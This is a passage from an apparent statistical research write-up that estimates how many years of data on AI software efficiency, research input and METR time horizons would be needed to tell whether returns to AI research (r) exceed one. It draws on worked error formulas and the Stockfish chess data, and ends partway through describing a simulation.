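Most of the series are too short for the usual statistical test of whether surprises are permanent, so the conclusion depends on pooling many technologies and assuming that they share one value of θ. Using yearly averages may have created some of the carry-over. Dropping the 13 technologies without a clear trend also removed some whose noise was large compared with their growth, which probably makes technological progress look steadier than it is.

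With those reservations, the sample gives a rough idea of how uneven AI progress might be. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less evenly. Their straight-line fit is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly log rate of improvement, which gives 0.72 for an efficiency growth rate of 0.92. Their alternative fit, on logarithmic scales, gives 0.48. As an illustration, adjusting these two values for runs of good and bad years and dividing by √11 gives a log standard error between 0.22 and 0.33 after eleven years, from progress shocks alone. The 0.92 rate is slightly outside the range of the data, since the fastest technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved at 0.84 per year.

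### Could the shocks fade?

The Jones model suggests that some surprises are temporary. Ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises, so a lucky discovery that puts efficiency ahead of its steady path slows later progress, and the lead gradually disappears. If research input keeps growing at its usual rate, a small lead takes about 0.69/(β × g_A) years to shrink by half. With g_A at 0.92, that is nine months if β is 1 and three years if β is 0.25, the value in Forethought's August 2025 estimate.

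If leads fade within months, progress shocks act much like measurement noise over a decade, and the error in the estimated growth rate eventually falls as T^(−3/2). But a discovery can also open up a new field of ideas instead of using up an old one. That would raise θ, the constant that sets the overall pace in the Jones model, and the gain would be permanent. The Transformer looks more like this kind of discovery.

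Farmer and Lafond's data cannot show which of the two rules holds for a technology that improves as fast as AI software. All but five of their 53 technologies improved at 0.12 per year or less. At 0.07 per year and with β equal to 1, a lead would take ten years to shrink by half, which is hard to distinguish from a permanent gain in a series of fifteen or twenty years. The slower rule is the safer assumption for planning, though the faster one may be closer to the truth.

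### Adding the errors together

Real data contain both kinds of noise, and usually a systematic error as well. If the three are independent, their variances add:

(standard error of g_A)² ≈ 12σ²/(nT³) + s²/T + b²

The new term, b, is the likely size of the systematic error, in the same yearly units as g_A. It does not depend on n or T. (When the analyst fits a line instead of using the end points, the middle term is strictly 1.2s²/T, a difference small enough to ignore here.)

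The table shows how the terms compare as a record gets longer. All figures are standard errors of g_A per year. The inputs are σ = 1 (a typical reading is off by a factor of 2.7), s = 0.5, b = 0.2 and four models a year. These values are illustrative, and no source reports them. The last column repeats the total with sixteen models a year.

| Years of data | Measurement noise | Progress shocks | Systematic error | Total | Total with four times as many models |
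|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Precision improves rapidly over the first few years, then slowly. Going from eight years to sixteen lowers the total only from 0.28 to 0.24. The extra models make a real difference after two years but almost none after eight.

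Progress shocks overtake measurement noise when the first two terms are equal, which happens at

T = (σ/s) × √(12/n)

In the table, that is about three and a half years. With 21 models a year, it would be a year and a half. So unless the measurements are very imprecise or progress is unusually smooth, anyone with a decade of data has already gained most of the benefit of the T^(−3/2) rule.

The right value of b is much harder to guess. Tadepalli notes that estimates of efficiency growth differ by an order of magnitude between sources. The four estimates pooled in that paper have a standard deviation of 0.48 per year, which falls to 0.13 if the lowest estimate (0.09, which leaves out gains from scale) is excluded. This spread is only a crude guide to b, because some of it is ordinary noise and some arises because the studies measure different things. Still, if b is near 0.48, it is larger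 than every other entry in the table from the fourth year onwards, and waiting for more data would improve precision very little.

### Eleven years of language models

The 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023. Its interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to a log standard error of 0.295.

Suppose the series continues for six more years, to 2029, with everything else unchanged. If measurement noise causes all of the error, then

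0.295 × (11/17)^(3/2) = 0.15

If progress shocks cause all of it, then

0.295 × (11/17)^(1/2) = 0.24

With a central halving time of 8.4 months, the 95% interval would be about 6.2 to 11.3 months in the first case and 5.3 to 13.4 months in the second. Under the slower rule, reaching 0.15 would take about 41 years of data in total, or until the early 2050s.

If developers had released four times as many models every year from the start, the measurement-noise error after eleven years would have been half as large, about 0.15. Six more years of data would reduce it by the same amount. An error from progress shocks would have stayed at 0.295 even with the extra models.

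Neither calculation quite fits how the study worked. If each of the 231 models had given an independent reading of efficiency, scattered around a straight line, an error as large as 0.295 would require σ to be about 14, meaning a typical reading was off by a factor of more than a million. At the study's central rate, efficiency rose only about 50,000-fold over the whole period.

A more plausible explanation is that researchers can't measure efficiency from a single model. They have to separate the effects of software efficiency and computing power on performance, and both increased over the same years. To do this, they rely on differences in computing power between models released at about the same time. If those differences don't widen over the years, the error in the efficiency trend eventually falls only as T^(−1/2), even when progress is perfectly smooth. For this kind of data, 0.15 by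 2029 is therefore optimistic whether measurement noise or progress shocks dominate. If the published interval covers only measurement noise, including progress shocks would raise today's figure from 0.295 to between 0.37 and 0.44, based on adding in quadrature the 0.22 to 0.33 estimated from other technologies.

### A tight interval around a moving rate

The analysis so far assumes that the growth rate is constant. METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which AI systems succeed half the time, show what can happen when it isn't. They reflect growth in hardware as well as software, so they do not measure g_A directly, but few other series track AI progress so closely.

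In January, METR (2026) published revised estimates of how fast the time horizon grows. It doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 (interval 162 to 223 days), and every 131 days among models released since 2023 (interval 107 to 161 days). If we treat the first interval as a 95% interval, the 2019 to 2025 growth rate has a log standard error of only 0.08, smaller than any available for software efficiency. But the growth rate since 2023 is about 50% higher, and its doubling time is well outside the interval for the full period.

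Part of that gap comes from a change in the test. The interval of 162 to 223 days comes from METR's original set of 170 tasks, and the interval of 107 to 161 days from a revised set of 228. On the original tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. That interval includes 196, so someone with only those tasks could not have ruled out an unchanged trend. The revision lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

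There is still good reason to think that progress sped up, because the trend is faster on both sets of tasks when the record starts later. On the original set, the doubling time is 196 days for the full record, 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. On the revised set, the corresponding figures are 196, 131 and 89 days, though the first uses the original results for models before 2023. The figures since 2024 are the most sensitive to noise because they cover less than two years.

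METR calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the systems' attempts at them, so the intervals measure how much the answer might change with a different set of tasks. They do not cover the chance that progress was unusually fast in those years, or that the pace was about to change. A narrow interval of this kind shows that the first term in the formula is small, but not whether the other two are.

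Some systematic errors have little effect on an estimated growth rate. If every reading is too high by the same factor, the trend line on a log scale moves up but its slope stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

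An error that grows over time changes the estimated growth rate. If the readings were right for the first models and 2.3 times too high for the last ones six years later, that would add 0.14 per year to a growth rate of about 1.3. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such bias, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a smaller error of this kind, a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent figures by as much as 20%.

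The pace may have changed again since then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, which was already the fastest stretch of the time-horizon record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

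When the growth rate changes, including older data makes the estimate more precise but biases it toward the old rate. Suppose efficiency grew at 1.0 per year for four years and then at 2.0 for one. The five-year average is 1.2, which is far from the current rate however small its standard error. Using only the latest year removes that bias but multiplies the standard error by about 2.2 if progress shocks dominate and by about 11 if measurement noise does.

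For most technologies, old data are worth keeping. Farmer and Lafond found clear breaks in some of their series, but longer windows still produced better forecasts overall. AI forecasters have had less success with the long-run trend. In January 2026, when the best time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted what it would be at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes raising that to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real. Within weeks, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

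That measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval corresponds to a log standard error of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, and 0.25 for OpenAI's older o3. The tests had too few long tasks to separate the best models. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

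The formula for measurement noise assumes that σ stays constant, but here it more than doubled within a year. The increase came at the end of the line, where errors change the slope most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and found that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and progress still looked exponential. Longer tasks can bring σ back down for a while, but METR will need to keep adding them as fast as the models improve.

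## How many years would it take to tell a value above one from a value below one?

The answer depends mainly on how far r is from one. If r is 2, between 12 and 16 years of data, counted from 2012, should be enough to show that it is above one, so researchers could know by about 2028. If r is 1.5, it would take between 18 and 46 years. If r is 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, it would take at least 58 years, possibly more than 1,600. These figures assume that researchers know exactly how fast research input has grown. Given the present uncertainty about that growth, no amount of data on software efficiency could reliably show that an r of 1.5 is above one.

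A search of research papers posted since June 2025 found no power analysis of r, which would calculate how much data a study needs to tell r apart from one. The figures below are therefore illustrations, worked out by hand from published error margins.

### How precise the estimate has to be

On a log scale the threshold of one becomes zero, because the natural log of one is zero. Suppose that a study's estimate of ln r varies around the true value in a bell curve with standard error s. The 95% interval then lies wholly above the threshold only if the estimate is larger than 1.96s. When r really is above one, the probability of that is

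power = Φ(ln r / s − 1.96)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard errors above its centre. It reaches 0.80 when x is 0.84. The study therefore has 80% power when ln r is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error, and the largest error it can afford is

s = |ln r| / 2.8

The vertical bars denote the absolute value of ln r, so an r of 0.5 is exactly as easy to tell from one as an r of 2.

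If the true r is 2, a log standard error of 0.25 is enough, and the data are already close to that. The error must be no more than 0.145 for an r of 1.5, 0.065 for 1.2 and 0.024 for 1.07. To reach 0.024, even with research input known perfectly, researchers would have to measure an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 per year to within about 0.02. Published central estimates of that rate range from 0.09, counting only gains that do not depend on scale, to 2.30.

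### From precision to years

The best starting point is the 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which covered the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 and had a log standard error of 0.295. As more years arrive, that error falls as T^(−3/2) if measurement noise dominates and as T^(−1/2) if progress shocks do. Call these the fast rule and the slow rule. The total number of years needed to reach an error of s is then

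fast rule: T = 11 × (0.295/s)^(2/3)

slow rule: T = 11 × (0.295/s)²

For an r of 1.5, the error has to fall by a factor of 0.295/0.1448, or 2.04. Raising 2.04 to the power 2/3 gives 1.61, and multiplying that by 11 gives about 18 years. Squaring 2.04 instead gives 4.15, and multiplying that by 11 gives about 46 years. The table repeats both calculations for the other values of r, taking research input growth as known.

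| True r | Largest log standard error | Years of data, fast rule | Year reached | Years of data, slow rule | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 12 | 2024 | 16 | 2028 |
| 1.5 or 0.67 | 0.145 | 18 | 2030 | 46 | 2058 |
| 1.2 or 0.83 | 0.065 | 30 | 2042 | 226 | 2238 |
| 1.07 or 0.93 | 0.024 | 58 | 2070 | Over 1,600 | After 3600 |

These are total years, and about 14 of them have already passed. If r is 2 and the fast rule holds, someone updating the 2024 study could probably show now that r is above one. But the years since 2023 may be less informative than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that training compute estimates are uncertain for models released since 2024, which sit at the end of the trend line, where errors matter most. The slow rule is also more likely to apply to the 2024 study, because it has to separate the effects of better software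 from those of more computing power.

With only the original 11 years of data, the chance of detecting that r differs from one is about 65% if r is 2, 28% if it is 1.5, 9% if it is 1.2 and 6% if it is 1.07. The last figure is barely above the 5% chance of finding a difference when r is exactly one.

When power is this low, even a clear result can mislead. If the true r were 1.2, a study with an error of 0.295 would need an estimate of at least 1.78, about 50% above the true value, to place r above one. This is a reason to be careful with *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill estimate r at 1.89 for language models, with the lower end of the 90% range just above one. If we treat that range as an ordinary confidence interval, a study of the same precision would produce one wholly above one about 14% of the time if the true r were 1.2 and 5%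 of the time if it were exactly one, so the result favours an r above one only weakly.

### Why closeness to one matters so much

Substituting the required precision into the slow rule gives a total of 7.5/(ln r)² years. Halving the distance between r and one on the log scale quadruples the total years needed under the slow rule and multiplies them by 1.6 under the fast rule.

The wait depends more on r than on the other assumptions, mostly because r varies more. Moving r from 2 to 1.07 shrinks ln r by a factor of ten, which multiplies the wait by about 105 under the slow rule and 4.7 under the fast rule. Raising the starting error by half, from 0.295 to 0.44, multiplies the wait by 2.2 under the slow rule and 1.3 under the fast rule. Demanding 90% power instead of 80% multiplies it by 1.3 and 1.1. The choice of rule makes a large difference only when r is close to one. Switching from the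 fast rule to the slow rule lengthens the wait from 12 years to 16 if r is 2, and from 58 years to more than 1,600 if r is 1.07.

This makes it hard to plan a study, because deciding how long to collect data requires knowing r first. If Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 is right, 13 years of data are enough under the fast rule and 19 under the slow one. If their 1.26 for computer vision applies to AI software in general, the figures are 26 and 141. Both estimates lie well inside Tadepalli's 95% range, so we can't tell from current evidence whether we will have the answer soon or in more than a century.

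If r is close to one, it would also be hard to check whether a policy had worked. Tadepalli suggests that a policymaker could rule out an explosion, within that paper's model, by capping efficiency progress so that r stays at or below one. From the baseline of 1.07, the cap would have to lower r by only about 6%. But the policymaker could not tell from growth data, for decades at least, whether the cap had brought r down to one or below.

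The largest figures in the table assume that r stays the same for the whole period, but r has to fall eventually as software approaches its limits. They are therefore not forecasts, and a wait of 226 years means that this method will not answer the question.

### The limit set by research input

Because r is a ratio, errors in the growth of research input (g_R) affect it just as much as errors in efficiency growth (g_A). If the two are independent, then

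s² = (log standard error of g_A)² + (log standard error of g_R)²

Tadepalli puts g_R between 0.64 and 1.15 per year and treats every value in that range as equally likely on a log scale. The standard deviation of such a flat distribution is its width divided by √12, so the log standard error of g_R is

ln(1.15/0.64) / √12 = 0.586/3.46 = 0.169

More years of data would not reduce this error, because it comes mostly from disagreement about what to count. The baseline of 0.86 is based only on the staff of AI laboratories. The top of the range also includes computing power for experiments, which has grown at 1.3 per year and has two thirds of the weight (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15). Tadepalli set the bottom of the range by mirroring the top. Another decade of payroll records would make the estimate of staff growth more exact, but would not settle whether to count staff alone.

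For an r of 2, the total error can be no more than 0.248. With an error of 0.169 in research input, the error in efficiency growth can be no more than 0.18. That takes about 15 years of data under the fast rule and 29 under the slow rule, compared with 12 and 16 without the input error. For an r of 1.5, the total error can be no more than 0.145. The input error alone is larger than that, so no amount of efficiency data is enough.

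The test can only ever reach 80% power if the true r differs from one by at least 2.8 × 0.169 = 0.47 on the log scale, which means it is above about 1.6 or below about 0.62. Of the central estimates for AI software so far, only Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 falls outside the range between these two values. Even if researchers knew efficiency growth perfectly, their chance of showing that r differs from one would be 67% for a true r of 1.5, 19% for 1.2 and 7% for 1.07.

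The width of the band depends on how much researchers disagree about inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates in which staff at the leading laboratories grows two- to threefold a year. If staff were the only input that mattered, and every rate in that range were equally likely on a log scale, the input error would be 0.13 and the upper cut-off would fall to about 1.45. If the range instead extended down to 0.21, the growth rate of research staff across the whole AI sector, the error would be 0.49 and the cut-off would rise to about 4.

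A count that misses the same share of researchers every year still gives the right growth rate. But if the share it misses rises from a tenth to a half over ten years, it understates growth by 0.06 per year, about 7% of Tadepalli's 0.86. That is as large as the gap between 1.07 and 1. Chan and colleagues likewise point out that leaving out neighbouring fields distorts r unless those fields grow at the same rate as the ones included.

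Ho and Whitfill used papers on language processing as one measure of research input, but language models also rely on ideas from other fields. For example, work in computer vision largely inspired residual connections, which carry information past some of a network's layers. Ho and Whitfill also expect that academic staff and computing power have grown more slowly than the laboratories' have. Including academic staff and computing power would lower g_R and raise r, but nobody has good records of how much computing power academic researchers have had.

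The input error may even grow. AI systems now do part of the research, so the computing power they run on is also an input. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of this computing power laboratories use for research. As AI systems take over more of the work, a count of human staff will become a worse measure of total input.

### Eleven years of computer chess

The best data on returns to software research come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers improve in public. Erdil and colleagues used its records from 2013 to 2024. The developers estimate how much each new version gains in Elo, a rating of playing strength based on game results. They have also measured how much strength the program gains from a faster computer. Erdil and colleagues used these measurements to convert each rating gain into the extra computing that would have had the same effect. A gain of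 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency.

The measure of research input was the number of tests per day on Fishtest, a network of computers that tries out proposed changes by playing games. This provided a daily record of input to compare with 255 measurements of efficiency. No comparable record exists for AI software.

Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the Jones model that allows for sudden jumps like the one in 2020. The fit gave λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, so r was 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The test counts seemed to affect progress, since a relationship this strong would appear by chance about 0.4% of the time if they had no effect. The researchers also fitted the model to the first 80% of the readings and used it to predict the rest. The later readings were about 16 times as probable under the model with test counts as under one without them, which the researchers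 describe as only a slight advantage.

To show with 80% power that an r of 0.825 is below one, the standard error would have to fall to 0.175/2.8, or about 0.06, which is 2.4 times smaller than it is now. That would take 20 years of data in total under the fast rule (until 2033) and 63 under the slow rule (until 2076). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* rounds r to 0.83, which would raise the slow-rule total to 67 years. Doing the calculation on the log scale would raise it to 77. Because such small changes can move the answer by more than a decade, only the rough size of these figures is meaningful.

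Neither rule fits chess exactly. The surprises in the fitted model are real changes in the pace of progress, which points to the slow rule. But the estimated β implies that a lead shrinks by half in about three years, so the surprises would partly average out over several decades. Another jump as large as the one in 2020 could also move the estimate a good deal, and histories simulated from the fitted model seldom contain one that large.

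If r for chess is 0.825, the existing study had only about a 21% chance of showing that it was below one, so its failure to do so is very weak evidence that r is one or higher. Epoch AI similarly treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion and does not rule out an r above one. It gives the chess estimate more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software because the chess data are better. The chess data also measure how efficiently a program runs, which determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers could support.

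Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for the productivity of the whole US economy, using yearly figures from 1948 to 2014. When they kept only the fits in which more researchers speed up progress, r was 0.251 with a standard error of 0.056. That error is 22% of the estimate, slightly worse than the 18% for chess. But the economy's r is easy to place because it is 13 standard errors below one, while the chess estimate is only a little over one standard error below.

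The chess study has problems that more years of data would not fix. Erdil and colleagues note that one could argue for measuring input narrowly, such as by the number of people working on the leading chess programs, or broadly, such as by the number of people in the world working on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow measure can grow far faster than the broad one. Volunteers may also run more tests when progress looks promising, which would make the test counts partly a result of progress as well as a cause. The usual remedy is to find something that affects progress only by changing the number of tests. Erdil and colleagues could not find one, and the method usually makes estimates noisier, so using it would require more years of data.

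The choice of method matters even more. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and test counts by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. On the log scale, the gap between 2.4 and 0.825 is nearly six times the standard error. The simple ratio works best when input rises steadily and λ is large, but in chess λ is only about 0.4. Tadepalli's 1.07 for AI software is also a simple ratio, and nobody has a daily record of AI research to check it against.

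### What the published error margins contain

The years in the table depend on the starting error of 0.295, and the rules for shrinking it apply only to random error. The published interval may not be a good measure of random error.

The starting error probably leaves out some random error. If it covers only measurement noise, adding progress shocks of the size seen in other technologies raises it to between 0.37 and 0.44. Under the slow rule, showing that r is above one would then take 25 to 35 years of data instead of 16 if r is 2, and 72 to 102 years instead of 46 if r is 1.5.

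The interval may also include some error that more data would not reduce. If, for illustration, a fixed error of 0.2 accounts for part of the 0.295, distinguishing an r of 2 from 1 would take 14 years under the fast rule or 24 under the slow rule. With that fixed error, an r of 1.5 could not be distinguished from 1 even if research input were known perfectly.

For the Bayesian estimates, the correction could go the other way. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so part of the width of their ranges comes from their prior assumptions. Yearly readings could quickly replace those assumptions, and the ranges might then narrow faster than either rule predicts. The new data could also move the central estimate. Erdil and colleagues found that when their method is given only one growth rate, it tends to account for unexpectedly slow progress partly through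 a low r. But Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software progress was steady, and they suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. If so, their ranges are too narrow.

The interval and the range for research input don't account for some errors, which Chan and colleagues note don't all bias r in the same direction. Crediting software with gains that depended on growing hardware makes the estimate of r too high, and leaving out post-training makes it too low. No one knows whether the returns to research are similar for training efficiency, which most estimates use, and for the efficiency of running trained models.

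With the input error at 0.169, another fixed error of about 0.18 would mean that no number of further years of data could distinguish even an r of 2 from one. The central estimates of efficiency growth in Tadepalli's pool already differ by more than 0.18.

### Is the 5% test the right one?

A 95% interval is a convention, and a forecaster might reasonably settle for an 80% interval wholly on one side of one. That would lower the required ratio of ln r to the standard error from 2.8 to 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. If research input were known perfectly, the existing 11 years of data would be enough for an r of 2. An r of 1.5 would take 15 years under the fast rule or 26 under the slow one, and an r of 1.2 would take 25 or 130. An r of 1.07 would still take 48 years or about 940.

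With the input error included, the weaker test makes it possible to tell an r of 1.5 from one, but only after 25 years under the fast rule or about 120 under the slow rule. The weaker test also gives more false alarms. If r were exactly one, the 80% interval would lie wholly above one 10% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the 95% interval.

Other changes to the standard make the wait longer. A government mainly worried about missing a real danger might want 95% power, which raises the two figures for an r of 1.5 with known inputs from 18 to 21 years and from 46 to 76. Forecasters are also unlikely to wait for a date fixed in advance. If they repeat the test every year, false alarms become more likely, so each test has to be stricter. Some precautions, however, make sense on much weaker evidence than any of these tests require.

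Failing to distinguish an r of 1.07 from 1 would be a smaller loss than the table suggests, because the values above one that are hardest to detect also give people the most time to react. If β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four and a half months, progress in the simple model becomes ten times faster after about 8 months if r is 2, 14 months if r is 1.5, 2.6 years if r is 1.2, and seven years if r is 1.07.

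Finally, one may not be the right value to test against. If Ho and Whitfill are right about the need for experimental computing power, progress accelerates only if r is above about three. Today's data would already be good enough to show that a true r of 1.07 is below three, even though showing that it is above one would take decades. Telling 1.07 from three requires a log standard error of at most 0.37, and today's error, including the uncertainty about research input, is about 0.34. A true r of 1.89 would be harder to tell from three. If research input were known perfectly, showing that r was below three would take 16 years of data under the fast rule or 35 under the slow one. With the present input error, the test would never quite reach 80% power.

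## When do extra years add little information?

The waiting times calculated above treat r as the ratio of two steady growth rates. Steady growth makes that ratio valid, but it also prevents researchers from estimating the two exponents, λ and β, separately. They can learn that λ is, say, 1.07 times β, but not whether both are small or both are large, no matter how many years of data they have. A change in the growth of research input can let them estimate each exponent, but an analyst who overlooks the change will get r wrong too.

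### What steady growth hides

Taking logs of the Jones model turns it into something close to an ordinary regression:

ln g_A = ln θ + λ ln I − β ln A

Erdil and colleagues give a version of the equation for data that come in short periods. It expresses efficiency growth during a period in terms of efficiency at the start of the period and average research input during it.

Estimating λ takes periods with similar efficiency but different amounts of research. A steady growth path has none, because ln I and ln A both rise along straight lines. If we choose units that make I and A equal to one at the start, then ln I = g_R t and ln A = g_A t, and the regression becomes

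ln g_A = ln θ + (λ g_R − β g_A) t

The bracket is zero on a steady path, so the data fix only the ratio of λ to β. With growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, for example, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.47 fit perfectly, and so do λ = 2 and β = 1.87. Both pairs imply the same history, no matter how many years the data cover.

The smaller and larger exponents imply different futures, although r is 1.07 in both cases. If AI systems take over the research on fixed hardware and the first doubling of efficiency takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 15 years with the smaller exponents and after about four years with the larger ones.

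More data can't pin down β if the level of technology, A, is an abstract index with no natural units, as Tadepalli treats it. Squaring the index halves β without changing anything observable, so only ratios such as r have a definite value in that model. If A is instead a measured quantity such as software efficiency, β has a definite value, but a steady record still isn't enough to determine it.

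Real growth is never perfectly steady, and the irregularities carry some information about λ. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much. If ln I and ln A have a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of each estimated exponent is larger than it would be without the correlation by a factor of

1/(1 − ρ²)

If input and efficiency have a correlation of 0.9, separating λ from β takes about 5 times as many readings as it would if they moved independently. The factor rises to about 50 at a correlation of 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. At 0.99, a thousand readings therefore separate λ from β only about as well as 20 independent ones would.

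Extra years also raise the correlation, because both series keep growing while their deviations from trend stay the same size. Suppose that research input grows at 0.86 per year and typically strays from its trend by a factor of 1.4, while efficiency stays on a straight line. The correlation is then 0.99 over ten years and 0.9975 over twenty, so the variance inflation factor rises from 50 to about 200. Doubling both the number of readings and their spread would have cut the variance of λ to an eighth if the correlation had stayed the same, but because the correlation rises, the variance only halves.

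With one reading a year, and if ln g_A typically differs from its expected value by 0.5, the standard error of λ is 0.45 after ten years and 0.32 after twenty. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 200 years. Extra years do make the estimate of r more precise, because a longer trend is a stricter test of whether λ g_R equals β g_A.

### The fewest readings that could work

The Jones model has an exact solution between any two dates, t₁ and t₂:

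[A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β] / β = θ × (the total of I^λ from t₁ to t₂)

Each period of growth therefore supplies one equation. The model has three unknowns (λ, β and θ), so finding them takes at least three periods. The size of the noise is a fourth unknown, which is why Erdil and colleagues give a minimum of four data points. Each data point is a period of growth with an efficiency reading at each end, so four consecutive periods need five readings.

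Four periods are enough only if they differ. On a steady path, every period gives the same two equations: λ g_R equals β g_A, and θ equals the growth rate of efficiency (in the units chosen above). Since there are three unknowns, even a hundred such periods would not be enough to determine them all.

### After a break in input growth

Tadepalli derives from the Jones model how efficiency growth behaves away from the steady path:

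d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

If research input starts growing faster, the first term becomes larger than the second, and efficiency growth rises until the two are equal again. Until then, dividing efficiency growth by input growth gives too low a value of r.

Suppose that r is 1.07 and λ is 0.5, and that input growth suddenly doubles from 0.86 to 1.72 per year. On the first day efficiency is still growing at 0.92, so the measured ratio drops from 1.07 to about 0.54. Solving the equation gives the ratio t years later:

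measured ratio = 1.07 / (1 + e^(−1.72λt))

It reaches 0.75 after one year and 0.99 after three. The table compares this with other values of λ, changing β each time to keep r at 1.07. The figures are illustrations worked out by hand, and no source reports them.

| Years since input growth doubled | Measured ratio if λ = 0.25 | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
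| 3 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.07 |

The speed of the recovery depends on λ, so an analyst who knows when the break happened can estimate λ by fitting the whole path. But averaging across the break gives a wrong answer. With five years of growth before the doubling and three years after it, the overall ratio is 0.93, which puts r below one when its true value is above one. Measuring the two growth rates more precisely would only narrow the interval around 0.93.

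A slowdown in input growth causes the opposite error. If input growth halves from 1.72 to 0.86 and λ is 0.5, the measured ratio jumps to 2.14 and is still 1.24 three years later.

Noise limits how much we can learn from a single break. Three years after the doubling, log efficiency is 0.59 higher if λ is 1 than if it is 0.5. This gap never exceeds 0.74, because growth settles at the same rate in both cases. If shocks to progress are permanent and have a yearly size of 0.5, as earlier, they add up to a typical error of 0.87 after three years and 1.6 after ten. Waiting longer after the break therefore soon stops helping, and another break would add more information than another decade of steady growth. If the shocks fade, later years continue to help, because the gap remains while the noise averages out.

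AI research may well have gone through a break of this kind. Tadepalli notes that staff at the leading laboratories has grown rapidly since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while the main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025. That estimate alone gives an r of 1.36. As an illustration, if the growth rate of staff had doubled overnight when ChatGPT was released, and λ is 0.5, efficiency growth over the measured period would have averaged only 71% of its eventual rate, and the true r would be about 1.9. If λ is 1, it would have averaged 86% of that rate, and the true r would be about 1.6.

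So λ matters even if we only want to know r. Existing estimates of λ are far too imprecise to distinguish 0.5 from 1. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues report a 90% range of 0.29 to 6.0.

The same equation explains why the simple ratio for computer chess is 2.4 while the fitted r is 0.825. With the fitted exponents, λ g_R is about 0.39 × 0.23, or 0.09, and β g_A is about 0.48 × 0.55, or 0.26. On a steady path the two would be equal. Their difference means that, under the fitted model, the growth rate of chess efficiency was falling by about 17% a year, so the ratio of 2.4 was measured while growth was still slowing.

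### A simulation to check the arithmetic

The formulas so far handle one complication at a time. A simulation can combine them, and it needs only a short program.

1. Choose the true values. A reasonable start is r = 1.07, λ = 0.5 and input growth of 0.86 per year, which makes β = λ/r = 0.467. For the noise, use progress shocks of s = 0.5 per year and measurement noise of σ = 1. Set A and I to one and θ to 0.92, so that the path starts out steady.
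2. Generate research input month by month. Each month, raise ln I by 0.86/12 plus a small random amount. In a separate set of runs, double the growth rate at a chosen date.
3. Generate progress. Each month, raise ln A by θA^(−β)I^λ/12 plus a random draw with standard deviation s/√12.
4. Hide most of the result. Keep the record of ln I and one noisy reading of ln A per quarter, up to year T. Put away the true efficiency, the exponents and everything after year T.
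5. Estimate r and its 95% interval from what is left. Do this once with the simple ratio and once by fitting the full Jones model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the parameter values that make the visible data most probable.
6. Repeat a thousand times for each length of record, such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 years. For each length, record the average width of the interval, the coverage (how often the interval contains the true r) and the power.

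The log regression won't work in step 5 because noisy readings sometimes fall from one quarter to the next, and a negative growth rate has no logarithm. With a thousand runs, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

Before trusting any new output, the reader should check that the program reproduces results already worked out by hand:

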